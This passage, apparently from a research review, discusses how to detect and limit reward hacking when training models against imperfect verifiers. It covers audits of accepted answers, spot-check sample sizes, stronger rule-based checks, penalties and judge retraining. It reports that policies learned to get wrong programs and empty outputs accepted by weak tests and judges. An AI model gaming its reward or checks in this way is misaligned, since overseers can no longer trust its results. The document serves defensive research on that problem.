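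Audits can also correct the training. Moya and colleagues identify accepted answers that are wrong and adjust each update to make them less likely. Before applying the adjustment, they remove the part that would change the overall acceptance rate. To a first approximation, the probability taken from wrong accepted answers then goes to correct accepted answers. On the digit task, auditing every accepted answer raised accuracy on new prompts from 2.2% to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter still gave 95.2%. The audits were always correct, which would be much harder to achieve for long proofs.

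People can notice a problem by spot-checking a fairly small random sample of accepted answers. If 5% of accepted answers are hacks, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If 1% are, the sample has to be about 300. The checks should continue throughout training, since Huang and colleagues' longest-lasting run looked healthy for 450 steps. People also need time to decide what counts as an error. When Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the stricter tests, the share judged truly wrong fell from 69% to 48% as the judging rules became more careful. Many of the others had failed because of faults in the stricter tests.

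Developers can also look for weak spots before training. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each task and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. These counts predicted which tasks would later reward bad programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Li and colleagues argue that some errors deserve priority. They compared two ways of repairing a verifier, each of which removed the same number of errors. Fixing the wrong answer shared by all problems left the model 8 points more accurate than fixing scattered errors, and 38 points more accurate at a higher learning rate.

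Combining rules with a model helps the judge recognise right answers, but the usual hybrid doesn't protect against hacking, because the rules can't reject an answer the model accepts. All of Huang and colleagues' hacked runs used such a hybrid. Rules are a better safeguard when they can reject an answer whatever the model's verdict. A program could give no reward to a response without a readable answer, much as Fetanat's syntax check would catch code that cannot run. This would probably have blocked the empty outputs that the fine-tuned judge wrongly accepted, but not a plausible wrong answer.

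A penalty for moving away from the starting model is another common safeguard, but it can also lower accuracy. In Li and colleagues' experiment with a different wrong answer for each problem, a strong penalty cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% because it preserved errors that training would otherwise have removed.

Retraining the judge on the policy's latest answers addresses the problem most directly, since the judge would be trained on each new trick soon after it appeared. Shao and colleagues retrained DeepSeekMath-V2's judge in this way as the model's proofs improved. But the other training runs described in this section kept the judge fixed, so they don't show how much retraining helps. The new labels would also have to come from people, tests or a different judge, because a judge trained on its own labels reinforces its blind spots.
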